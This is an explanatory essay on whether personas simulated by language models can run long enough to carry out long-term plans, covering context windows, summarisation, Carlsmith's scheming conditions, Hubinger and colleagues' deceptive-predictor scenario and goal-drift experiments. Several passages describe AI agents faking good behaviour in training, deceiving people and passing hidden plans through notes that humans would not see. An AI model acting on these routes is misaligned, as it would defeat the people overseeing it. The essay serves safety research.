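# Can agents simulated by language models run long enough to pursue long-term plans?

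## What is a simulated agent, and what ends its run?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It estimates what comes next in a document, and by doing this repeatedly it can produce stories, computer code or one side of a conversation. Much of this text is in the voice of a character, such as a narrator, a forum user or a helpful assistant. The character can have goals and take steps towards them, and those steps have effects outside the text once a program connects the model's output to an email account or a command line. Researchers who study the risks of AI have therefore asked whether such a character could carry out a long-term plan against human interests. One reason to doubt it is that a character usually lasts for only a single conversation or task. The strength of this reason depends on what kind of thing the character is and what ends it.

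### One token at a time

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define it as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which means that for any sequence of n tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a short program gives the model the text so far, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats with the longer text. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris". After "My favourite city is", it spreads over dozens of names, so a second run can pick a different city and continue differently from there.

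A chatbot needs little more than this loop. The operator's program supplies a preamble introducing a dialogue between a user and an assistant, adds the user's message, and has the model write the assistant's reply. When the user sends another message, the program adds it below and starts the loop again, so the text grows with every turn. A language agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools. Some of the assistant's lines are commands. The program runs each command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

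### The model and its characters

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed a strict distinction between a language model and the characters it produces, which Shanahan and colleagues adopted. The *simulator* is the language model, seen as a system that can continue a text as many different authors or characters would. A *simulated agent*, also called a simulacrum or persona, is a character that has its own goals and whose words or actions the model produces. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models with no further training after their initial training on text, held that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

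*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had so far trained only to predict text. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. One network has to keep track of both characters' goals and of what David hides from Linda. Asking whose side the network is on makes little sense, because after a slightly different opening it could just as well produce a David who gives up the job for Linda.

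Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy case to measure the separation between a language model and the agents it simulates. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, without author labels. Of the new articles he then sampled from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. Nearly two thirds of the articles were therefore consistent, even though the network's output as a whole contradicted itself. A linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token for 98% of articles it had not seen. When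 Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

Lists of random facts are very different from real writing, and Andreas warned that full-sized models infer the author of a text less cleanly. The ones he tried in 2022 sometimes contradicted themselves from one sentence to the next. But the experiment shows how a character can arise without anyone choosing it. The model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. If the loop happens to draw the word "sentient" in a sentence about rutabagas, a plausible continuation then has to fit an author who thinks root vegetables have feelings, and the model must predict what else such a person would believe.

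A *persona* can also span more than one document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because they respond to each kind of situation consistently. By this definition, two runs of a chatbot may show the same persona even though no information passes between them.

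### How training favours one character

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further before selling it. In this second phase, called post-training, they show it conversations in which an assistant answers well, and they apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that highly scored responses become more probable. Marks and colleagues hold that the model still predicts what a character would say after this training, and that post-training refines one particular character, which they call the Assistant.

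Some of the evidence comes from training that changed models' behavior much more broadly than intended. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into computer code, the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect went away when the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the user's message to ask for flaws. The request changes what sort of person would write the code, and that seems to be what the model learns.

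The model can still play other characters after post-training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the Assistant as a privileged persona among many, and post-training as a process that changes how likely each persona is to appear without eliminating the others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how close the current character is to the Assistant. In one conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress, the model's activity moved along this direction away from the Assistant over successive turns.

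Developers have since added a lot of a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming problems, mathematics or long computer tasks and a program checks the results. This training makes whatever text leads to a good score more likely, without anyone demonstrating how a character should behave. People disagree about whether "simulated agent" still describes the resulting model.

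*How does reinforcement learning affect models* accepts that training on example conversations selects among characters a model has already learned. If a model has learned both a rude Larry and a helpful Alice, this training can move it towards Alice, but it could still produce Larry. The essay treats reinforcement learning as more than selection. *RL creates split personas* proposes that, with enough training on tasks, a model adopts whichever persona earns reward in each context, including that persona's beliefs about where it is. The same model could then be scrupulous in conversation and reckless in a hard coding task. The essay calls this far from proven.

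A more basic objection is that some of the model's computation doesn't belong to any character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) points out that a model can reason by proposing an answer, writing "wait", proposing a different one, and picking the best after a few rounds. The circuits that do this aren't specific to one character. The character still has some influence over which answers the model proposes and which it picks. For example, a friendly household robot on its way to the coffee machine would not think of kicking aside a baby in its path, or would reject the idea after considering it.

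Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which plays the Assistant to further its own alien goals. A router falls in between. It is a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves something the training rewarded, such as keeping users engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim.

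Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides of whether a model has goals outside the personas it simulates. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as though it were a line in the data of a programming notebook. A plain text predictor would do the same, and the behavior shows no obvious hidden goal. In the other test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message announcing a coin flip, where heads meant a task that the Assistant likes and tails meant one that it strongly dislikes. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, so the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They expect that much longer post-training could allow goals outside any persona, but they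 had not found their account a less reliable guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, expects real systems to mix the properties of tools, agents and simulators in proportions that depend on their training. That seems the safest reading of the evidence so far. A commenter on *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says the distinction between model and character matters less as the character becomes more unified.

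The dispute bears on how long an agent lasts only because it affects whether the agent's goals carry over to a new run. If a particular text called up the character and its goals, the goals are lost when that text is gone, but if training has put them into the network, every new run starts with them. On either view, the new run starts without any memory of what the old one did or how far it had got with a plan.

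### Why only text carries over

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. The model therefore has access to a simulated agent's plans, and to anything the agent has learned since it began, such as the user's name or the cause of a bug, only as text in its input. A *run* is one continuous use of a model on one growing record of this text, from the first input until generation stops for good. The model computes nothing between calls. If the program sends the whole record again, the agent continues where it left off, even if the next call goes to a different machine. If the program leaves the record out, the result is a *reset*, a new start without the text of the earlier run.

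Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the party we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity that belongs to a thread of conversational memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a million people using one model at the same time would be talking to a million such entities, and deleting one thread would not affect the others.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little state a chatbot keeps outside the text. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, each of which narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the user gives up and asks for the solution, the chatbot names an object from that set. If the user regenerates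 that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. The chatbot can keep to one object if it writes its choice down at the start, perhaps in a monologue hidden from the user, and the program includes that monologue in later calls.

A secret plan is like the secret object. The model may well produce hints consistent with some plan, but it can rely on the plan's details in a later step only if it wrote them out earlier or can easily work them out again from the text so far.

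Between steps, a program can keep a cache that resembles a memory, but everything in it can be recomputed from the text and the weights. The cache stores intermediate values, called keys and values, which the network computes for each token and needs when it processes later ones. Suppose the input is 10,000 tokens long and the reply is 1,000. Without a cache, the network would process 10,000 tokens to produce the first token of the reply, 10,001 to produce the second, and so on, for a total of 10,499,500. With a cache, it processes each token once, for a total of 10,999. If an operator deletes the cache, the model can compute the same values again, apart from small rounding differences. This takes time and money, but the agent loses nothing that it had found out.

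A model's *context window* limits how long the text can grow. It is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once, and both the input and the model's output count towards it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. In February 2024, Google let a first group of developers try Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

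### What ends a run

Generation usually stops when the model produces a stop token, a special token that post-training teaches it to place at the end of a reply. The surrounding program detects the token and leaves the loop. In a chat this usually suspends the run, since the user may answer, but in a one-off request, such as translating a letter, nothing follows and the run is over. Operators also cap the length of a single reply, which can cut it off mid-sentence. The program may send the unfinished sentence back to the model, which will then finish it.

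When the window is full, some services refuse longer requests, and others drop the oldest text to make room. The other causes of a run ending are outside the text: the task, the people involved, or the machines.

| What happens | What goes | What stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model produces a stop token | Nothing, if another turn follows; otherwise the chance to act again | The record, if the program saves it |
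| The reply reaches its output limit | The rest of the reply, which no one had yet generated | The text up to the cut, from which a new call can go on |
| The text fills the context window | Room for new tokens, or whatever old text the program drops to make room | The rest of the record, and a full copy if the program keeps one elsewhere |
| The agent finishes its task | The working text: reasoning, dead ends, findings it did not use | The product, such as code, files and sent messages |
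| The user leaves | The next turn | The saved conversation, until someone deletes it |
| Time or money runs out | The steps still to come | Partial results, and a record that can go on if someone extends the limit |
| A training episode ends | The text of the episode, as far as later runs are concerned | A small change in the weights |
| A test episode ends | The test environment and the files in it | A score and usually a log; the weights stay the same |
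| The operator shuts the system down | Anything the program had not yet saved | Saved records and files, and the weights |
| The developer retires the model | Access to this particular simulator | Transcripts, which another model can continue, and perhaps the weights in storage |

In most of these cases the record survives somewhere but is no longer sent to a model. Someone with a copy could resume the run a year later, and the character would carry on with no sign of the gap unless the new input mentioned the date. Whoever holds the record decides whether that happens. A simulated agent that only produces text cannot restart itself, though one with tools may be able to leave notes or files for a later run.

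When a user leaves, nothing in the text marks the departure. The assistant's last reply ends with a stop token, like every reply before it, and no further call follows. The character gets no chance to say goodbye or prepare for the end. Whether the run has ended becomes clear only in retrospect, since the user may reopen the conversation a month later.

A run leaves the model unchanged unless it is a training episode. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several separate attempts at the same problem, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable. Later runs have no record of these episodes, but they inherit tendencies from them. If the attempts that checked their work did better, later runs will check their work more often. A fact or plan that came up in only one episode would have much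 less effect on later runs, if any.

After the model simulating an agent is retired, the agent's transcripts remain, and a newer model can continue them. The newer model will probably keep the character's tone and stated aims, but because its weights differ, it may make the character act in ways the old model would not have. Whether that counts as the same agent is partly a matter of definition. For a long-term plan, it matters more in practice whether the newer model continues the plan, which depends on what the transcript contains and what the model's post-training favours.

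### How long a window lasts

At 50 tokens a second, a model fills a one-million-token context window in 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. This figure assumes that the model writes every token itself without pausing, so it is not a limit on how long an agent can run.

Language agents open files, read web pages and receive the output of programs, which fills the context window far faster than the model could by writing. If an agent takes in nine tokens for every one it produces, a million-token window is full after the agent has written 100,000 tokens, which takes 33 minutes at about 50 tokens per second. Waiting uses no tokens, so an agent that starts a twelve-hour computation and then reads a one-line result uses only a few dozen tokens in half a day. If the window were the only limit, an assistant that exchanges a few hundred words a week with one user could run for decades.

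### Replacing old text with a summary

An agent's work can continue past the limit of its context window. When the record approaches that limit, the surrounding program can ask the model to summarise the task, the decisions so far, the state of the files and the next steps. The program then sets up a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few exchanges, and the agent continues from there. Developers often call this compaction. To an observer the agent has not stopped, and because the new context is derived from the old one, it makes sense to call this the same run. Compaction falls between continuing a conversation and resetting it, and the shorter the summary, the closer it is to a reset.

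If the summary takes up 10,000 tokens, a window of one million tokens has room for 990,000 more, which the agent would fill in 5.5 hours at the same speed. An agent that wrote without pause for a week would fill the window about thirty times.

Each summary replaces a hundred tokens with one. It loses the exact wording, many of the reasons behind decisions, and records of failed attempts, which the agent may then repeat. If the user asked once, early on, that a certain folder be left alone, that request survives only if the summary includes it. Because each summary draws on the one before, an omitted detail is lost permanently unless it is also in a file that the agent can open. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 4% chance of surviving thirty. Real summaries keep some details more reliably than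 others. The main goal of a task will probably survive nearly every time, while a passing remark may be left out of the first summary. A plan that the agent never stated openly is especially hard to preserve, since the summary would have to state it.

The character may also become less definite. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, which narrows as the conversation continues. If a summary of a few pages replaces several hours of text, more characters fit again. This may matter little for the ordinary Assistant, because post-training keeps most of the probability on it whatever the text contains. It matters more for a character whose traits come from one conversation, such as a rogue AI that a user has drawn out over a hundred turns. If the summary lists only the files changed and the tests still to run, the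 next call may well bring back the Assistant, which will continue the task in place of the rogue.

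## Why would a short run stop a long-term plan?

For decades, most researchers assumed that a highly capable AI would be a long-lived agent with lasting goals, and that it would learn from its actions and might seek power. *Role Architectures*, an essay on using language models for consequential tasks, calls this assumption outdated, because language models became intelligent without inherent goals and without learning as an agent does. Short runs also seem reassuring, because a plan to gain power over several years appears to need an agent that lasts that long, and a simulated agent is usually gone within hours.

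However, a long-term plan may need only a little work from the agent. An agent could spend ten minutes hiding a flaw in a widely used program, and the flaw might stay there for years. Short runs only hinder plans that need the agent to act again later. A plan to take power from humans would probably require this, because people would react and the agent would have to respond.

### Six conditions

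A simulated agent can carry out a long-term plan only if six conditions all hold at once. A run that ends after one task affects some of these conditions much more than others.

| The agent must | Effect of a short run |
| --- | --- |
| Have a goal beyond the run | None directly. An agent that exists for a minute can still care about next year |
| Recognise its situation | Less time to collect clues, though the agent starts with everything the weights contain |
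| Remain the same agent | Helps the agent, since its goal has less time to change |
| Be able to act on the world | Fewer actions. Their reach depends on the agent's tools and on who reads its output |
| Keep running or pass the plan on | Blocks the plan, if nothing from this run influences a later one |
| Not be stopped | People can end the plan by doing nothing, but they also have less time to notice it |

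Carlsmith gives a shorter list in *Scheming AIs* (2023) of what a model needs in order to behave well in training so as to gain power afterwards. The model has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about what happens after the current training episode, and believe that scoring well now will serve that goal because it "or some other AIs" will get more power as a result. The agent itself doesn't have to survive the episode. It can do its part and then stop running if it expects later copies or other systems to bring about the outcome it wants.

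Carlsmith also points out that a model whose goals concern only the current episode might still fake good behavior to gain power within it, especially if the episode is quite long. An agent with a year-long run could be dangerous without having any goal beyond the run. Short runs do reduce this danger, because they limit what an agent can gain for a goal that ends with the run.

Since every condition has to hold, the chance of success is a product of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Carlsmith used this method in 2021 to estimate the risk of humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, summarise the part of his estimate that applies once AGI exists:

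- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones
- 0.65 that some system then meets inputs that make it seek power
- 0.4 that its power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

The product is about 0.1. According to the argument from short runs, one factor in a chain like this is so close to zero that the others hardly matter.

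Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower such estimates by about a factor of ten, because people can read the files where these agents keep their beliefs, goals and plans. Their argument doesn't depend on short runs. The agents they have in mind keep these files from one day to the next. In one experiment they describe, an agent in a simulated town woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day winning over the other residents.

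### Where the goal comes from

Whether the end of a run removes a goal depends on what gave the agent that goal. A forum answer on how language models could come to pursue goals lists five routes:

- The model imitates an agent.
- Someone uses the model to find out which actions would have led to a given result, for example by having it complete "At 8 pm the deal went through, because at 7 pm …", and then takes those actions.
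- The model learns some goal-directed reasoning because this helps it predict text, and the reasoning carries over to other situations in ways no one foresaw.
- Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to accomplish a goal.
- A surrounding program has the model predict the consequences of many possible actions, and picks the action with the best consequences.

A goal can disappear with the text that prompted it only when the model is imitating an agent. When a program chooses actions by their predicted consequences, the goal is in the program, so it persists however short each call to the model is. A chess program could call the model a thousand times, to judge one position each time, and still play to win.

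According to the forum answer, imitation was the most common route at the time, and fairly safe as long as the imitated agent had good aims. The answer describes reasoning that arises from prediction alone as more speculative, but also the most worrying. A model that predicted text well only to serve some other goal would have the same reason to do well on safety tests.

None of the five routes guarantees a goal that extends beyond the run. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* defines a motivation as a pattern in the model that favours actions it expects to lead to some result, which can be as modest as closing an open bracket. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time, unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. This exception covers many agent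 programs, whose whole purpose is to give a model a lasting aim.

It is also hard to verify that an agent has no such goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from a model's internal states. If that is right, a developer who relies on an agent having no long-term goals is relying on an interpretation of the model, which is a good reason to want the other conditions to fail as well.

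### An agent inside a prediction

A reply in the same forum discussion held that it makes very little difference whether the model is an agent or only simulates one, though some people find the distinction reassuring. The simulated agent can treat the language model as part of its environment, along with the outside world, so the problem moves from the boundary between the model and the world to the boundary between the agent and the model. The agent could deceive people so that the model keeps simulating it, and try to gain power in the outside world.

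The reply conceded that an extra boundary might make the agent less likely to reach the real world, but argued against counting on this. The relation between a model and the world, it said, seems much more complicated than the relation between an agent and the model simulating it, so the boundary that simulation adds is the easier one to cross. That seems right, but the reply assumes an agent that already knows it is in a simulation and wants to stay there, which are two of the harder conditions to meet.

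*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes a danger that requires neither a long run nor an agent that knows about the model. It treats a language model as a pure predictor, which uses its input as evidence about the world to predict what would probably come next. Part of this is guessing who wrote the text. An exceptionally strong chess game recorded in 1990 was probably played by human masters, but by 2022 at least one player in such a game was almost certainly a computer. As AI systems improve, a predictor has more reason to attribute any impressive piece of work to an AI.

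Suppose someone asks such a predictor for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. Humans are very unlikely to have one by then, so the predictor may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the document to manipulate its readers. In that case, it will write what it predicts that AI would have written. The whole run produces only this document, so any long-term plan has to be in it, and the people who trust the document carry the plan out. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should take.

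One remedy they discuss is to split the research into parts and use many parallel runs, each predicting only a short stretch of time. They warn against feeding the output of one run into the next, because humans are much less likely to produce a year's worth of research overnight than over a year. The chance that a hostile AI already exists and faked everything stays about the same, however strange the text becomes.

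Some invented numbers show how quickly this could go wrong. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of b = one in a million to such an AI existing, and a probability of h to humans having produced the text. If the AI could fake any text at all, its share of the prediction is b / (b + h). Suppose also that h starts near 1 and falls by a factor of a hundred each time someone feeds research back in. The AI's share is then 0.01% after one round, 1% after two, 50% after three and 99% after four. This can happen even if each run is as short as before, because the risk comes from the text passed between runs.

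There are good reasons to doubt that current assistants work like this. The argument is about pure predictors, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how well it fits models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also thought that the models they tried mostly wrote as if in the present, even when the prompt gave a future date. In their most direct example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ended an essay on the future of AI by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. They note that the model's later training may have biased it towards saying so. The essay was also bland, so the example doesn't show a model predicting a hostile AI.

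### Independent and linked runs

The strength of the argument from short runs depends mostly on whether one run affects the next. In another example with invented numbers, a run takes up a certain hostile plan with probability 0.001, and the plan needs five successive runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five take it up is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

If the first run leaves a note that later runs read, and each later run that finds the plan under way continues it with probability 0.5, the chance of success becomes 0.001 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0000625, or about 6 in 100,000. The note makes success more than 60 billion times as likely, even though a fresh run is no more hostile than before.

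Successive runs can also follow the same plan without a note passing between them. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that training produced a model that takes up the plan in every run, and that otherwise it produced one that never does. If we don't know which model we have, the chance that a single run takes up the plan is still 0.001. But the chance that five runs in a row do so is also 0.001, provided the agent can tell from its surroundings in each run what to do next.

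Companies run popular models a great many times, so the chance for one chain of five runs isn't the one that matters most. With a million chains that don't affect each other:

| How the five runs are related | One chain succeeds | At least one of a million chains succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁵ | About one in a billion |
| The first run leaves a note | About 6 in 100,000 | Practically certain, with about 62 successes expected |
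| Training gave every run the same disposition | 1 in 1,000 | Still 1 in 1,000 |

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about how many predictions it is safe to sample. If each prediction has an independent probability p of coming from a deceptive agent, the first such agent should be expected after about 1/p samples, or a thousand if p is 0.001. But if the model already assigns probability 0 or 1 to such agents being behind the text, and only its users are unsure which, then the samples are either all bad or all fine, and taking more of them doesn't raise the risk.

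The cases also differ in how easily a test would reveal the problem. If each run independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking up the plan, a developer who tries 1,000 fresh runs has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If every run has the same disposition, the first test shows it, unless the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Fresh runs don't show the effect of a note, so the developer has to test runs that can read notes left by earlier ones.

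The result with a note depends heavily on the probability that a later run follows the note, because the calculation multiplies by that probability four times. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the million chains have about a one in ten chance of producing even one success. Below roughly 0.18, they produce fewer than one success on average. Training a model to distrust instructions it finds in files could therefore make success much less likely, even if the training worked only most of the time.

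Users can also break a chain. In a forum exchange about simulators, one participant worried that a model might behave well with most prompts and catastrophically with a few, and that no one would know until they tried. Another replied that this sensitivity to prompts might also prevent harm, since a user's input could interrupt a simulated agent in the middle of a series of dangerous actions. If a user diverts three runs in ten, the expected number of successes in the example falls from about 62 to about ten, a much smaller reduction than independence produces. This also requires a user who keeps writing. An agent that takes 500 steps on one instruction mostly reads the output of programs, with no user to divert it.

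Runs that take up the plan independently may not stay separate. The million chains contain five million runs, of which about 5,000 take up the plan. These fail because each is nearly always alone in its chain. If they all used the same storage and could build on each other's work, five would be enough. *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes how such links form between agents. One agent writes a hypothesis to storage, a second finds it and changes its search, a third summarises the results, and a fourth inherits the summary without repeating the experiments. This looks like communication between individuals, but it starts to work like the memory of a single system, and the fourth agent's probabilities then depend heavily on what the first one wrote.

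### People run long-lived agents on purpose

The most damaging objection to the argument from short runs comes from a comment on Mikhail Samin's post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*. The post suggested that long runs might by themselves favour increasingly goal-directed characters. The commenter found this entirely plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people will deliberately run a smart enough model as an agent long before anyone accidentally runs one for long enough, and with enough tools, to pose a threat. In the commenter's view, they will tell the model that it is an assistant that wants to accomplish some aim, and have it make a plan and carry it out. Even before that, the commenter expected people to build more elaborate programs that make dangerous agents out of less capable models.

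Such programs can use summaries to get past the limits of one run. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* describes another method. When the prompt is about to become too cluttered, the program prompts the model for a high-level description of the next step, then starts a second loop with only the information needed for that step. Each loop can be brief, and these short runs help the program continue the task for as long as the operator wants.

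In the example above, an operator who wants a task finished will try to raise the 0.5 chance that a handover succeeds as close to 1 as possible. At 0.99, four handovers in a row succeed 96% of the time. The operator also supplies an aim that lasts beyond any one run, a description of the agent's circumstances, and tools, which make up much of the rest of the chain. The agent still needs an aim that conflicts with human interests, and people have to fail to stop it.

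Another commenter on Samin's post argued for a different limit. A model with fixed weights can't learn from its mistakes, so it needs a reminder in the prompt for every oddity of the real world, such as a DNA printer that requires a different format for some commands. Each reminder takes up tokens that the agent could have used for something else, so the commenter expected the agent to keep making basic errors. Samin answered that context windows might grow, and that an agent could use notes until it had proper external memory. The commenter also expected the limit to be temporary, because customers would soon be able to train models on their own experience. This argument is stronger than the one from short runs in one respect, because it would apply even to an agent that never stops. But it concerns the agent's competence, which tends to improve from one model to the next.

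The original argument still holds, but only for a character that appears in an ordinary chat, with no tools and no memory that later runs can read. If a user draws out a persona that talks about taking over the world and then closes the window, that persona's plan is very probably over. The exceptions are a plan that works through whoever reads the output, as in the scenario of Hubinger and colleagues, and a disposition that training has put into every run.

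When people deliberately keep an agent running, the task the operator set is more likely to carry over than a hostile plan, which would have to survive the same handovers. A model with an aim its operator didn't know about would have to work out from its input that it was part of an agent, form a plan to steer that agent, and store the plan where a later call would find it but a human observer wouldn't. Alternatively, it could leave the task in a state from which the next call would probably arrive at a similar plan by itself. That is possible in principle, but it is hard to do reliably and works only if the later calls share the same aim.

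Handovers between runs offer much less protection when the harm comes from doing the assigned task. Suppose a company tells an agent to increase sales over the coming year, and in an early run the agent discovers that misleading customers about refunds works well. It records the tactic in its notes as a success. In later runs, the agent gets the same goal from the company and the tactic from its notes, so the practice can continue without a secret plan in any run.

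## Can a simulated agent hold to one goal through a long run?

Suppose a company has an agent run a small shop for a year and tells it to keep the customers happy. The agent might misread a delivery date in March and base every later order on the mistake, while still trying to keep the customers happy. It might start to put profit ahead of the customers, which would be *goal drift*, a gradual departure from its original goal. Or the simulated character itself might change, so that a careful shopkeeper in January talks like a mystic by June. The owner would see a badly run shop in each case, but the remedies are different.

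All of these problems can grow with the length of a run, because the model continues the text in its context window, and the agent's own work makes up more and more of that text. The owner's instructions may still be at the top, but they become a few lines among thousands. A wrong date in the record looks like any other fact. Forty purchases made for profit look like the habits of someone who wants profit, and a long exchange about machine consciousness is more typical of a philosopher than of a shopkeeper.

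### How errors add up

The usual measure of how much an agent can do before it goes wrong is its *time horizon*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes agents' time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

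A 16-hour horizon therefore means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours. The agent itself might need one hour or thirty, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against reading it as the time an agent can safely be left alone. They add that the tasks are fairly clean, and that many real uses need much better odds than 50%.

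In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks near the length at which the model fails half the time, and for this model that length is close to that of the longest tasks in the set.

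If the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a t-hour task is 2^(−t/16). That chance is 80% for a task of about 5.2 hours. For a 720-hour task, which would take a person about four months of full-time work, it is 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 in 10¹⁴.

The measured 80% horizon is well below 5.2 hours, so a constant failure rate doesn't fit. Mythos Preview fails more of the shorter tasks than a constant rate predicts, and its success then falls more slowly as tasks get longer. One possible reason is that tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves with every 4 hours of task length for half of the tasks, and with every 64 hours for the rest. The average comes fairly close to METR's two figures, but the predicted chance of finishing the long task is very different. A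 logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall by about 44% each time the task length doubles, gives yet another prediction.

| Assumption | 3.1-hour task | 16-hour task | 720-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same failure rate throughout | 87% | 50% | 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| Half the tasks hard, half easy | 78% | 45% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Logistic curve through both of METR's figures | 80% | 50% | 4% |

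The estimates for the long task differ by a factor of more than a trillion. None of them is a measurement, and the 16 hours they start from is only a lower bound. Time horizons are therefore very weak evidence about tasks that take months.

An agent can also lower its failure rate by checking its work, since a mistake is fatal only if the agent misses it or can't undo it. If the agent in the constant-rate example catches and repairs 90% of its otherwise fatal mistakes, its chance of completing the 720-hour task rises from 3 in 10¹⁴ to about 4%. If it catches and repairs 99%, the chance is 73%. Programming suits this approach because tests reveal many faults and the agent can always go back to an earlier version of the code. Zhu and Cai report that the time-horizon researchers credit part of the growth in horizons to models adapting better to their mistakes.

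Checking one step at a time can miss mistakes in how the steps fit together. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models update the records of a simulated world as a story unfolded. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model can correctly record that the courier arrived and the gate opened, but leave out that the guard got the card. One model, GLM 5.3 Flash, met about 75% of the requirements for individual events and objects, but only 57% of those for cause, order and timing. The models had no goal of their own in this test, but anyone who carries out a plan over months has to keep the same kind of record.

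An agent also has fewer chances to repair a mistake in a hostile plan than a bug in a programming task, because it can't make people forget that they caught it copying passwords, for example.

### Goal drift in a trading firm

An agent that makes no mistakes might still drift away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), using a simulated investment firm called Apex Capital. They made an agent the firm's portfolio manager and told it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals.

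Each step of the simulation stood for three months, in which the agent read market data and traded stocks. For 30 steps it also received news articles about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The researchers compared each agent's investments with those the same model made without pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2, where the maximum was 1.

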